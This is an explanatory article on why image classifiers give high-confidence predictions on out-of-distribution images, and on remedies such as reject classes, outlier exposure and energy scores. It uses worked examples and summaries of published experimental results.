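# Training image classifiers on outliers to prevent high-confidence errors

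## High-confidence errors on images that belong to no class

An image classifier, nowadays nearly always a neural network, sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Its training set usually contains only images of those classes, and it can output only those classes, so it cannot indicate that an image shows something else. A network trained on cats and dogs must label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and it may assign that label a probability close to 100%. Researchers call an image that belongs to none of the classes an outlier, or an out-of-distribution image. The training set defines what counts as an outlier, as the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so the same aeroplane is an ordinary image for a network trained to sort vehicles.

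Such errors matter because a classifier in use receives images that nobody selected for it. A common safeguard is to send low-confidence predictions to a person for review, but this misses confident errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical system that makes confident diagnoses when it should flag the patient for a doctor.

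One proposed remedy is to show the network outliers during training. The network learns either to put them in an extra class or to divide its probability almost equally among the existing classes, a method known as outlier exposure. Both versions require training the network, while many other detection methods work on one that is already trained. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also objected that no finite training set can cover the endless supply of possible outliers.

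### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the n logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image gets the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that sum gives 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for horse. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these, 93.6%.

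The division forces the probabilities to add up to one whatever the image shows. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same three percentages as 4, 1 and 0. If an image that belongs to none of the classes lowers all three logits equally, the output doesn't change. Confidence can't fall below 1/n, here 33.3%, and it is that low only when all the logits are equal. Hendrycks and Gimpel partly attribute the high confidence to the exponential, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Raising the cat logit from 4 to 7 increases the confidence from 93.6% to 99.7%.

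### Features that separate classes

Softmax explains why some class must score highest, but not why one often does so by a wide margin on an unrelated image. The wide margin arises because training rewards the network for telling the classes apart. If ear shape is enough to separate cats from dogs, the network need not learn what a whole cat looks like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane, which looks like neither animal but may happen to have the features that separate them.

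As a toy example, suppose a network measures how pointed the shapes in an image are, on a scale where the dogs in the training set lie near −1 and the cats near +1. If the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by four times that measurement, the network classifies a typical cat correctly with 98.2% confidence. An aeroplane with sharp wings might measure 3, far above any training image, and the network would classify it as a cat with over 99.999% confidence.

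The general version of this idea comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, who discovered that a search can produce unrecognisable images with near-certain labels. A classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, and in a space with so many dimensions the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the area that the training examples occupy. An image deep inside the region can get high confidence however little it resembles those examples. Their pictures fit the explanation. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif over and over, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little, which suggests that the network was adding up parts without much regard to the whole object. (For networks built from a common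 type of unit, the ReLU, there is even a theorem that confidence approaches 100% as one scales up almost any input without limit.)

In a small test of this idea, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and an outlier detector built on these features did barely better than guessing. The researchers also point out that confidence reflects doubt about which label is right, whereas spotting an outlier requires doubt about whether any label is right. A filter on confidence may therefore throw out an ordinary photograph that contains objects from two of the classifier's classes, since such photographs tend to get low confidence.

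Some of the evidence for high-confidence errors on outliers is probably weaker than it looks, because some of the recorded errors are correct answers. Confidence reportedly did not separate striped textures from ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. But Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected the usual outlier collections by eye and found that the striped pictures often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. In Places, a popular set of scenes, 59.5% of the images they sampled contained an object from one of the ImageNet classes.

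### Five kinds of image

A gross outlier looks nothing like the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. But some gross outliers are easy to reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested all-black images, which a broken camera might produce, and a simple confidence threshold rejected all of them for a vision transformer and two versions of a convolutional network.

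Near outliers resemble the training images. ImageNet has a class for the sea lion but not for the Galápagos fur seal, and the best detector in the same study failed to flag 98% of the fur seals. The boundary between near and gross outliers is not sharp. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's classes are too varied for such a rule, so the paper sorts its outlier sets by how difficult they are to detect. Its "far" group includes a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist, which *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists as near.

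Fooling images are produced by searching for high classifier confidence, and people cannot recognise them as the predicted class. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts from an all-black image and a target class, changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target rises. After 50,000 attempts, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 98.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 99.6% for a vision transformer, with 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels altered, respectively. The mean for ResNet-50 was lower, at 79.5%, because the search did not reach high confidence for some classes. A network that rejects an all-black image may therefore still give a near-certain label to one that is almost entirely black.

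An adversarial example, by contrast, starts as an image of a real class. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the photograph too small for people to notice, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes on unaltered images that belong to one of the classifier's classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected thousands of such images in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, including pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

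Outlier training is meant for images that belong to none of the listed classes: gross outliers, near outliers and fooling images. The panda and the alligator have a correct label, so a network that learned to reject them would still be failing at its task. Versions of the method differ in which outliers they train on. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses a large and varied auxiliary set, separate from the outliers in the test. Other versions use noise or fooling images.

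### Measuring the errors

The simplest measure is mean maximum confidence, the average of the confidence over a set of images. On outliers it should be low.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures separation instead. It is the probability that a random outlier gets lower confidence than a random ordinary image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Take ten invented values:

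- ordinary images: 99%, 98%, 97%, 95%, 88%
- outliers: 96%, 92%, 90%, 87%, 85%

The mean maximum confidence is 95.4% on the ordinary images and 90% on the outliers. The AUROC here is the share of the 25 pairs of one ordinary image and one outlier in which the ordinary image has the higher confidence. The ordinary images at 99%, 98% and 97% each score higher than all five outliers, the one at 95% scores higher than four, and the one at 88% scores higher than two. That makes 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

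FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the positives. Lower is better, but papers differ on which images count as positives. Liang and colleagues choose the ordinary images. With only five of them, catching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 88%. Three of the five outliers pass it, and the FPR95 is 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their work on outlier exposure, choose the outliers. To flag all five, the detector must flag everything at or below 96%, which includes two ordinary images, so the FPR95 is 40%. The *OpenOOD* benchmark treated ordinary images as positives in 2022 but switched to outliers in version 1.5. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

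AUROC has a blind spot of its own, since it depends only on the order of the values. If the ordinary images all scored between 97% and 99% and the outliers between 90% and 96%, the AUROC would be a perfect 100%, and the classifier would still be at least 90% confident about every outlier. Real networks come close to this. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the following on networks with no outlier training:

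| Known classes | Outliers | Mean maximum confidence on outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from other alphabets | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |

A network can also have fairly low confidence on images that belong to no class and still separate them poorly from ordinary images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Its confidence on photographs of classrooms averaged only 59%, but the AUROC was a poor 69% because its confidence on ordinary images averaged only 75%. Which measure matters depends on how a system uses the confidence. The digit classifier in the table can work tolerably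 in a system that compares confidence with a well-chosen threshold, but not in one that treats "91%" as the chance of being right.

### Four claims about the remedy

"Outlier training works" can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The network makes fewer confident errors on new images of the kind of outlier it saw in training.
2. It makes fewer confident errors on kinds of outlier it never saw.
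3. It keeps its confidence low even on images that a new search, run against the retrained network, has found.
4. A mathematical proof rules out high confidence for every image in a stated region.

In one network from Hein and colleagues, the effect of training on outliers varied widely with the test images. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about blurred noise. On fresh noise of that kind, its mean maximum confidence fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Results on unseen kinds of outliers were mixed. Confidence fell from 80.0% to 32.7% on photographs of house numbers but stayed at 76% on photographs of the CIFAR-100 classes. A search in the neighbourhood of each noise image then found images that received 98.5% confidence on average.

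Each claim also needs its own kind of test. Testing how a classifier handles unseen kinds of outliers requires test outliers that share no categories with the training outliers. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of their benchmark broke this rule, which turned the task into ordinary classification. A failed search for high-confidence errors is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a longer or better search might have found an error. Only a proof can rule such errors out, and it cannot cover all images, since a classifier should be confident about a clear photograph of a cat. The proof has to apply to a specified region, such as every image within a set distance of a given outlier, and give an upper bound on the classifier's confidence there.

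Training on outliers is merely a patch if it removes the errors its designers anticipated, and perhaps some related ones, but a new search still finds images that belong to no class and that the classifier labels with near certainty.

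## Adding fooling images to the training set as an extra class

Researchers give outliers their own class by adding an output, class n+1, to a network with n classes and putting images with that label in the training set. Training on junk is an old idea that Bromley and Denker (1993) used in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* to help digit recognisers reject bad input.

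Without a reject class, the cat, dog and horse network produces the same probabilities from the logits 4, 1 and 0 as from −6, −9 and −10. If we add a reject output whose logit is always 0, the network still labels the first image "cat", with 92.0% confidence, but assigns the second to the reject class with 99.7%. A constant reject logit therefore rejects images that lower every class logit. However, if an aeroplane's sharp wings raise the cat logit to 10, the network will still label it "cat" with over 99.9% confidence. To reject the aeroplane, the network must learn from examples to raise the reject logit on such images. Nguyen and colleagues took their examples from their own network's errors.

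### How the images were made

The experiments used two convolutional networks: LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. The main method for generating images was an evolutionary algorithm that stores, for each class, the image with the highest confidence so far. It picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. If the altered image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. The search needs only the network's output probabilities.

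The pictures depend heavily on how the algorithm represents an image. In the direct encoding, an image is a list of pixel values that start as noise and change independently, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. Changing this network affects the whole picture, so CPPN images tend to be symmetrical or repetitive. A third method, gradient ascent, calculates how each pixel affects the probability of the target class and shifts all the pixels to raise that probability, which requires access to the classifier's internals.

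On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations the direct encoding had a median of only 21.6%, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. CPPN images reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, slightly more than AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. (A few of the CPPN images, such as a chain-link fence and a strawberry, do resemble their class once the viewer knows the label, so not every one is a clear error.)

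Two AlexNets with different random starting points agreed on the top label for 64% of the images evolved on one or the other, though both gave at least 99% confidence to only 6%. The images therefore did not depend only on quirks of one trained network. When the search used the average output of three different networks, it still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes after 4,000 generations.

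### Retraining and searching again

To test whether negative examples would cure the problem, Nguyen and colleagues used a loop:

1. Search for CPPN images that fool network 1, and collect images from the first and last generations of many runs.
2. Add them to the training set as class n+1.
3. Train network 2 on the enlarged set.
4. Run a new search against network 2, and add what it finds to the same extra class.

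On MNIST, they continued until they had 15 networks, the original and 14 retrained ones. The first batch had 6,000 images, about as many as there are of each digit, and every later round added 1,000. The table gives each network's median confidence on the images newly evolved to fool it.

| Network | Extra-class images in its training set | Median confidence on newly evolved images |
|---|---|---|
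| 1 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 99.51% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 99.48% |
| 11 | 15,000 | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 99.93% |
| 14 | 18,000 | 99.15% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% |

Median confidence shows no downward trend as fooling images are added to the training set. Networks 4 and 7 look partly resistant, but in both cases the median was back above 97% one round later. The networks had learned the images they were shown. The published error rates imply that network 15 misclassified only about two of the 2,300 fooling images set aside for validation, yet a fresh search of 200 generations still produced new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%.

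The ImageNet result looks much better. After one round of retraining, the median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the extra class contained 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary ImageNet class, and Nguyen and colleagues report that retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. They also stopped after that round, and the MNIST table shows that one good round can be weak evidence that retraining works. The new search used the same CPPN generator as the old one, and they report no search against the retrained network with the direct encoding or gradient ascent.

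The choice of generator matters because the network had partly learned the generator's style. The website PicBreeder lets people evolve CPPN images by picking the ones they like, and many of the results are recognisable objects. The retrained network put 45 of 70 such images in the extra class, although it had never seen CPPN images like them. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned features common to CPPN images, which would explain why a search confined to CPPN images did so badly. It also means that the network was rejecting recognisable pictures because of how they were drawn.

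The researchers suspect that retraining helped on ImageNet but not on MNIST because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, since a CPPN can draw a digit's few strokes on a plain background, but its smooth patterns lack the texture of a photograph. The PicBreeder result also fits this explanation. The sevenfold imbalance can't fully explain the difference, because over-representing the fooling images did not help on MNIST.

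But the two experiments also differed in the network and the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, an image has to score high on one class and low on many similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their search did poorly on the many breeds of cats and dogs. The ImageNet search was less successful from the start, so a smaller change may have been enough to make it fail. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations.

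### The same test on newer networks

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on AlexNet, the newer convolutional network ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They used both older encodings and their own search, SPOOF, which changes one pixel at a time. Each time they retrained a network, they used 10,000 fooling images for training and 2,000 for validation, then ran the search again. The figures are median confidences over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

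| Network | Search | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| AlexNet | Direct encoding | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.6% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct encoding | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct encoding | 99.5% | 99.95% |
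| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.6% | 99.99% |

Retraining gave the vision transformer almost no protection. It helped greatly only for ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, and the paper does not explain why. The SPOOF results before and after retraining are not directly comparable, because the search had 50,000 attempts per class before retraining and 150,000 after. Retraining slowed SPOOF down, so the small rises in confidence come from the longer search.

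The first row is the closest to the original ImageNet experiment, but it doesn't reproduce the fall to 11.7%, even though the extra class was at least as over-represented. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues trained their second network for about ten days, while Gupta and colleagues trained only the last layer. A last layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, so it may be unable to learn what distinguishes a CPPN image. The newer results therefore show that the remedy fails on modern networks when only the last layer is trained. They are weaker evidence about full retraining, and like the original ImageNet test they cover only one round.

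CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search to find single images that each match many unrelated captions. They then trained a CLIP model based on a vision transformer for one pass through ImageNet, adding a noise image and a fooling image to every batch, both labelled "off-manifold". The search took one step for each training step, so the fooling image kept adapting as the model changed. Afterwards the model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but a new image evolved from scratch against the finished model scored about as high as real ImageNet photographs do on their own labels. The training used a very low learning rate, and stronger training might have worked better.

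Freiberger and colleagues had more success with a separate network trained only to detect fooling images, which classified 99.0% of test images correctly. But the same search procedure produced the fooling images for both training and testing, and the paper doesn't describe searching for images that could get past the detector.

### Rubbish class examples

If new fooling images keep turning up after every retraining, they are presumably common. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that they are everywhere and can be found without an elaborate search. The paper calls them rubbish class examples, degenerate inputs that a person would not assign to any of the training categories. Ideally, a classifier would give every class nearly equal probability on such an input.

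The paper attributes high-confidence errors on fooling images to linearity. In a linear classifier, the logit of class i is a weighted sum of the pixels, wᵢ·x. Moving a distance t from an image x in direction d changes that logit by t(wᵢ·d), so the gap between two logits eventually grows in proportion to t. Points far from the training data therefore tend to get more extreme predictions than points close to it. Deep networks are not linear, but common types are built from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges of input, which also makes them easy to train.

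To test this, the researchers fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted any probability above 50% as an error. A deep network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A linear classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 59.8%, so depth is not the cause. Replacing softmax in the deep network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit reduced its error rate to 68%.

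Fooling images for a chosen class were almost as easy to make. On CIFAR-10, the researchers took a noise image and shifted it once in the direction that raises the target class's probability. This succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for aeroplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that evolving images over thousands of generations was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They also argued that the geometry of the evolved images came from the search method and was not needed to fool the network. If so, training a classifier to reject that geometry solves only a small part of the problem.

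They also tried this remedy by training a network on Gaussian rubbish. The network then made no errors on fresh Gaussian noise and lost no accuracy on ordinary digits, but taking one gradient step from a noise image was still enough to fool it. This is the same pattern as in the MNIST loop, on a smaller scale.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, made no errors on the noise, even without special training. Its units respond only to inputs near a stored point, so it can't assign high confidence to inputs far from the data. But the units also fail to respond when images vary in ordinary ways, so the network generalises poorly. In attempts to build deep versions, every model whose units responded narrowly enough to resist adversarial examples fitted its own training set badly.

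### Would a generative model be harder to fool?

As an alternative, Nguyen and colleagues proposed using generative models. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means it learns only p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, y), and summing this over all labels gives p(x), a measure of how probable the image itself is. A system could then discount a confident label whenever p(x) is low. The researchers did not test the idea because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

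*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) took up this idea for the same reason, proposing a separate generative model of the images in each class. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) found that the generative classifiers it tested generally withstood gradient-based attacks better than discriminative ones. That evidence concerns altered images of real classes, though, and even for those images the results are mixed. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a generative model that misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits misclassified 97.5% of adversarial ones.

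A more basic problem is that the proposal is sound in theory, where p(x) is exact, but a trained model only estimates p(x), and the estimate can be badly wrong for the images that should be rejected. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign a higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images, so a rule that rejects images with low p(x) would let those photographs through.

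### Natural outliers in the extra class

The extra class can also be filled with ordinary images instead of fooling images. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, used pictures of things outside the network's original classes and called the extra class a dustbin class. For an MNIST network they used 10,000 images of the printed letters A to J. For CIFAR-10 they used 30,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, after removing the groups that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, such as vehicles and large carnivores.

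Without the extra class, the digit network had an average confidence of about 86% on the letters, and the CIFAR-10 network about 91% on the CIFAR-100 photographs. With the extra class, the networks rejected 99.96% of the letters and 95.36% of the photographs that were not used in training. These are good results on new images from a familiar source, but they don't show how the networks would handle textures or noise. The paper also includes no search for fooling images against the retrained networks.

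The paper focused mainly on adversarial examples, none of which appeared in training. The researchers used a separate network to alter each digit so that it would be mistaken for the class that network considered least likely. The ordinary classifier mislabelled 80.0% of the altered digits, and the one with a dustbin class mislabelled only 2.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting digits, which is safer than misreading them but leaves them unclassified. The share of altered digits classified correctly fell from 20.0% to 1.2%.

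Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues found in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (2018) that a very large dustbin class increases errors on ordinary images, while a small one adds little robustness. To represent the region between classes, they also added equal blends of two training images from different classes to the dustbin class. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) argues that the outliers should surround all the known classes evenly. If they cluster near one class, the network learns to reject images there but remains overconfident elsewhere.

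A network with a dustbin class still has to assign every possible image to some class, including images unlike anything in training. Roos (2020) argues that dividing up the whole space of images this way is one cause of adversarial examples.

The main alternative is outlier exposure, which adds no class and trains the network to be unsure about outliers. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) examined a method with the same aim. They concluded that it still allows arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, and recommended an explicit reject class instead. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also describes a theoretical advantage of the extra class. If the outliers in use come from the same source as those in training, an extra class leads to a score close to the best possible one for separating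 them from ordinary images, while the score implied by outlier exposure differs from the best possible one. Abbasi and Gagné's unused letters meet that condition, but an image that someone searches for after training does not.

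## Training for low confidence on a broad set of outliers

Outlier exposure trains the cat, dog and horse network to give each animal a probability of one third when shown an aeroplane, so a system can keep using low confidence as a warning sign. Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from large collections of real photographs, which are easy to download. They hoped the network would learn cues that also identify outliers outside those collections.

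### The loss and a single update

For an ordinary image x with label y, training reduces the usual loss, −log p_y(x), which is small when the right class gets a high probability. Outlier exposure adds a term for the outliers x′:

average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average of H(U, p(x′)) over outliers

Here H(U, p) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the n classes a probability of 1/n, and the network's output p:

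H(U, p) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

It reaches its minimum, log n, when the output is uniform. The number λ sets how much the outliers count.

Suppose the network gives the aeroplane a probability of 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for each of the other two classes. The outlier loss is 2.03, and its minimum is log 3, or 1.10. Its derivative with respect to each logit is pᵢ − 1/3, which is 0.57 for cat and −0.28 for each of the others. Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits with λ = 0.5, the cat logit would fall by 0.28, the others would rise by 0.14, and confidence would drop from 90% to 85.5%. The derivatives shrink as the probabilities become more equal, and they reach zero when each probability is one third.

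Training on outliers changes weights that the network also uses to process cats. Lowering the cat logit on every image would increase the loss on real cats. To reduce the loss on both ordinary images and outliers, the network needs features that differ between them. For example, a network that measures only how pointed the shapes are might learn to detect fur as well, so that pointed wings alone no longer count as evidence for a cat.

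The outlier loss can outweigh the classification loss. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, applied outlier exposure to a network that recognises apple leaf diseases. With a large λ and a high learning rate, the network drifted towards uniform outputs on the leaves as well as the outliers.

### The recipe and the first results

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tune a trained classifier, which means training it a little further. For the CIFAR sets, they fine-tuned a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, for ten epochs, or passes through the ordinary training set, with λ = 0.5. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Fine-tuning was so short that it often used only about 1% of the collection.

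Two classifiers needed larger images. One was for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at reduced size, and the other was for Places365, which has 365 types of scene. Their training outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 classes in standard ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned the Places365 classifier for only five epochs. They chose λ using artificial outliers, such as scrambled or colour-inverted training images, rather than the test outliers.

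The table gives averages over ten runs and eight or nine kinds of test outlier, none of which were used in training. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| Known classes | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
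| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

If people review every image that the CIFAR-10 classifier flags, they now have to look at about one in ten ordinary images instead of one in three.

The best evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of outliers comes from test images that look nothing like photographs. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 fell from 47.6% to 0.5% on noise made of two extreme pixel values, and from 16.2% to 0.6% on computer-drawn blobs. The house-number classifier, trained with photographs as outliers, detected emojis and other icons almost perfectly.

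Near outliers were much harder to detect. When the CIFAR-100 classifier had to flag CIFAR-10 photographs, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. On 69 types of scene missing from Places365, it rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. The training outliers for the Places365 classifier came from a collection organised mainly by object, so it probably learned to tell objects from scenes but not one type of scene from another.

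Some of the failures on noise came from scoring images by confidence. After outlier exposure, the Tiny ImageNet classifier reached an AUROC of only 76.5% on Gaussian noise, but scoring images by the cross-entropy H(U, p) raised this to 97.1%. Confidence depends only on the largest probability, while H(U, p) also reflects how small the others are. The outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) have the same confidence, but their cross-entropies are 2.03 and 3.11, so H(U, p) rates the first as more outlier-like. With this score, average FPR95 fell further, to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 19.6% on Places365.

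Training with outliers from the start worked even better on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell to 6.15%, but it takes more time and sometimes more memory. It may also need more data than is available for some applications. Shah could not get this training to converge stably on a training set of about 10,000 images and had to fine-tune an already trained classifier at a low learning rate instead.

### Calibration when half the images are outliers

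Since AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of correct predictions. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. An outlier has no correct label, so any prediction on it counts as wrong.

The test sets contained equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between average confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence. Every network first received temperature tuning, a standard correction that divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out ordinary images.

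| Known classes | Error with temperature tuning only | Error with outlier exposure added |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

Part of the remaining error arises because softmax confidence can't fall below 1/n, where n is the number of classes. Rescaling confidence so that its minimum is zero cut the CIFAR-10 error further, to 6.7%.

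These figures are the most direct evidence here that outlier exposure lowers confidence itself, but they depend on the even mix of outliers and ordinary images. If only one image in a thousand were an outlier, a network that was overconfident on outliers could still have a small calibration error, because nearly all its predictions would be on ordinary images.

### Why uniform outputs did better than a reject class

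Hendrycks and colleagues mention that classifiers with a reject class did not detect outliers as well as those with uniform outputs, but they give neither figures nor a reason. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* offers a likely explanation, based on what each network would output after ideal training with unlimited data. Let q be the probability that an image is ordinary and not one of the training outliers, and let c be the largest class probability if it is ordinary. A network with a reject class gives that class a probability of 1 − q, so a detector that looks only at the reject class ranks images by q. With outlier exposure, confidence is

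q × c + (1 − q)/n

The difference matters for an outlier unlike those in training. Suppose such an image gets q = 0.95, the same as a typical cat, so the reject class cannot separate them. If the network also splits its probability among the animal classes, c might be 0.5 for the outlier, against 0.98 for the cat. With three classes, outlier exposure then gives the outlier 49.2% confidence and the cat 94.8%. Confidence under uniform targets thus depends both on how closely an image resembles the training outliers and on how evenly the network divides its probability among the classes.

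The paper's experiments fit this account. They used the same network, schedule and training outliers for both methods, and measured the share of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on CIFAR-100 photographs, the detector that used only the reject class accepted 72.0% of them, compared with 54.1% for outlier exposure. On images of house numbers, the reject class did better, accepting 2.4% compared with 9.6%.

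The reject-class network can also use both signals. If the detector takes the largest probability among the ordinary classes, which is ideally q × c, the figure for CIFAR-100 photographs drops from 72.0% to 55.2%. On average across five combinations of known classes and training outliers, the two ways of using the reject class let through 19.3% and 19.6%, and outlier exposure lets through 19.5%. The advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues saw therefore probably came from how the detector used the outputs, or from other details of their set-up, and not because uniform targets are better in general.

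In Shah's experiment, by contrast, a network with an extra outlier class did better than outlier exposure. It separated apple leaves from cars, textures and flowers with an AUROC of at least 99.9% on each, while outlier exposure with the same 1,600 training outliers reached 87.3%, 93.3% and 82.6%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra class. Shah retrained the first network from general ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure only adjusted a finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The first network also had independent yes-or-no outputs instead of softmax, a change that improved detection considerably even without any training outliers.

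### Losses that use energy or margins

The derivatives in the aeroplane example add up to zero. Outlier exposure pushes only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use that level through a quantity called energy:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The logits 4, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as −6, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −4.07 and the second has an energy of +5.93. High energy indicates an outlier. One CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on an ordinary image and 0.99 on a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

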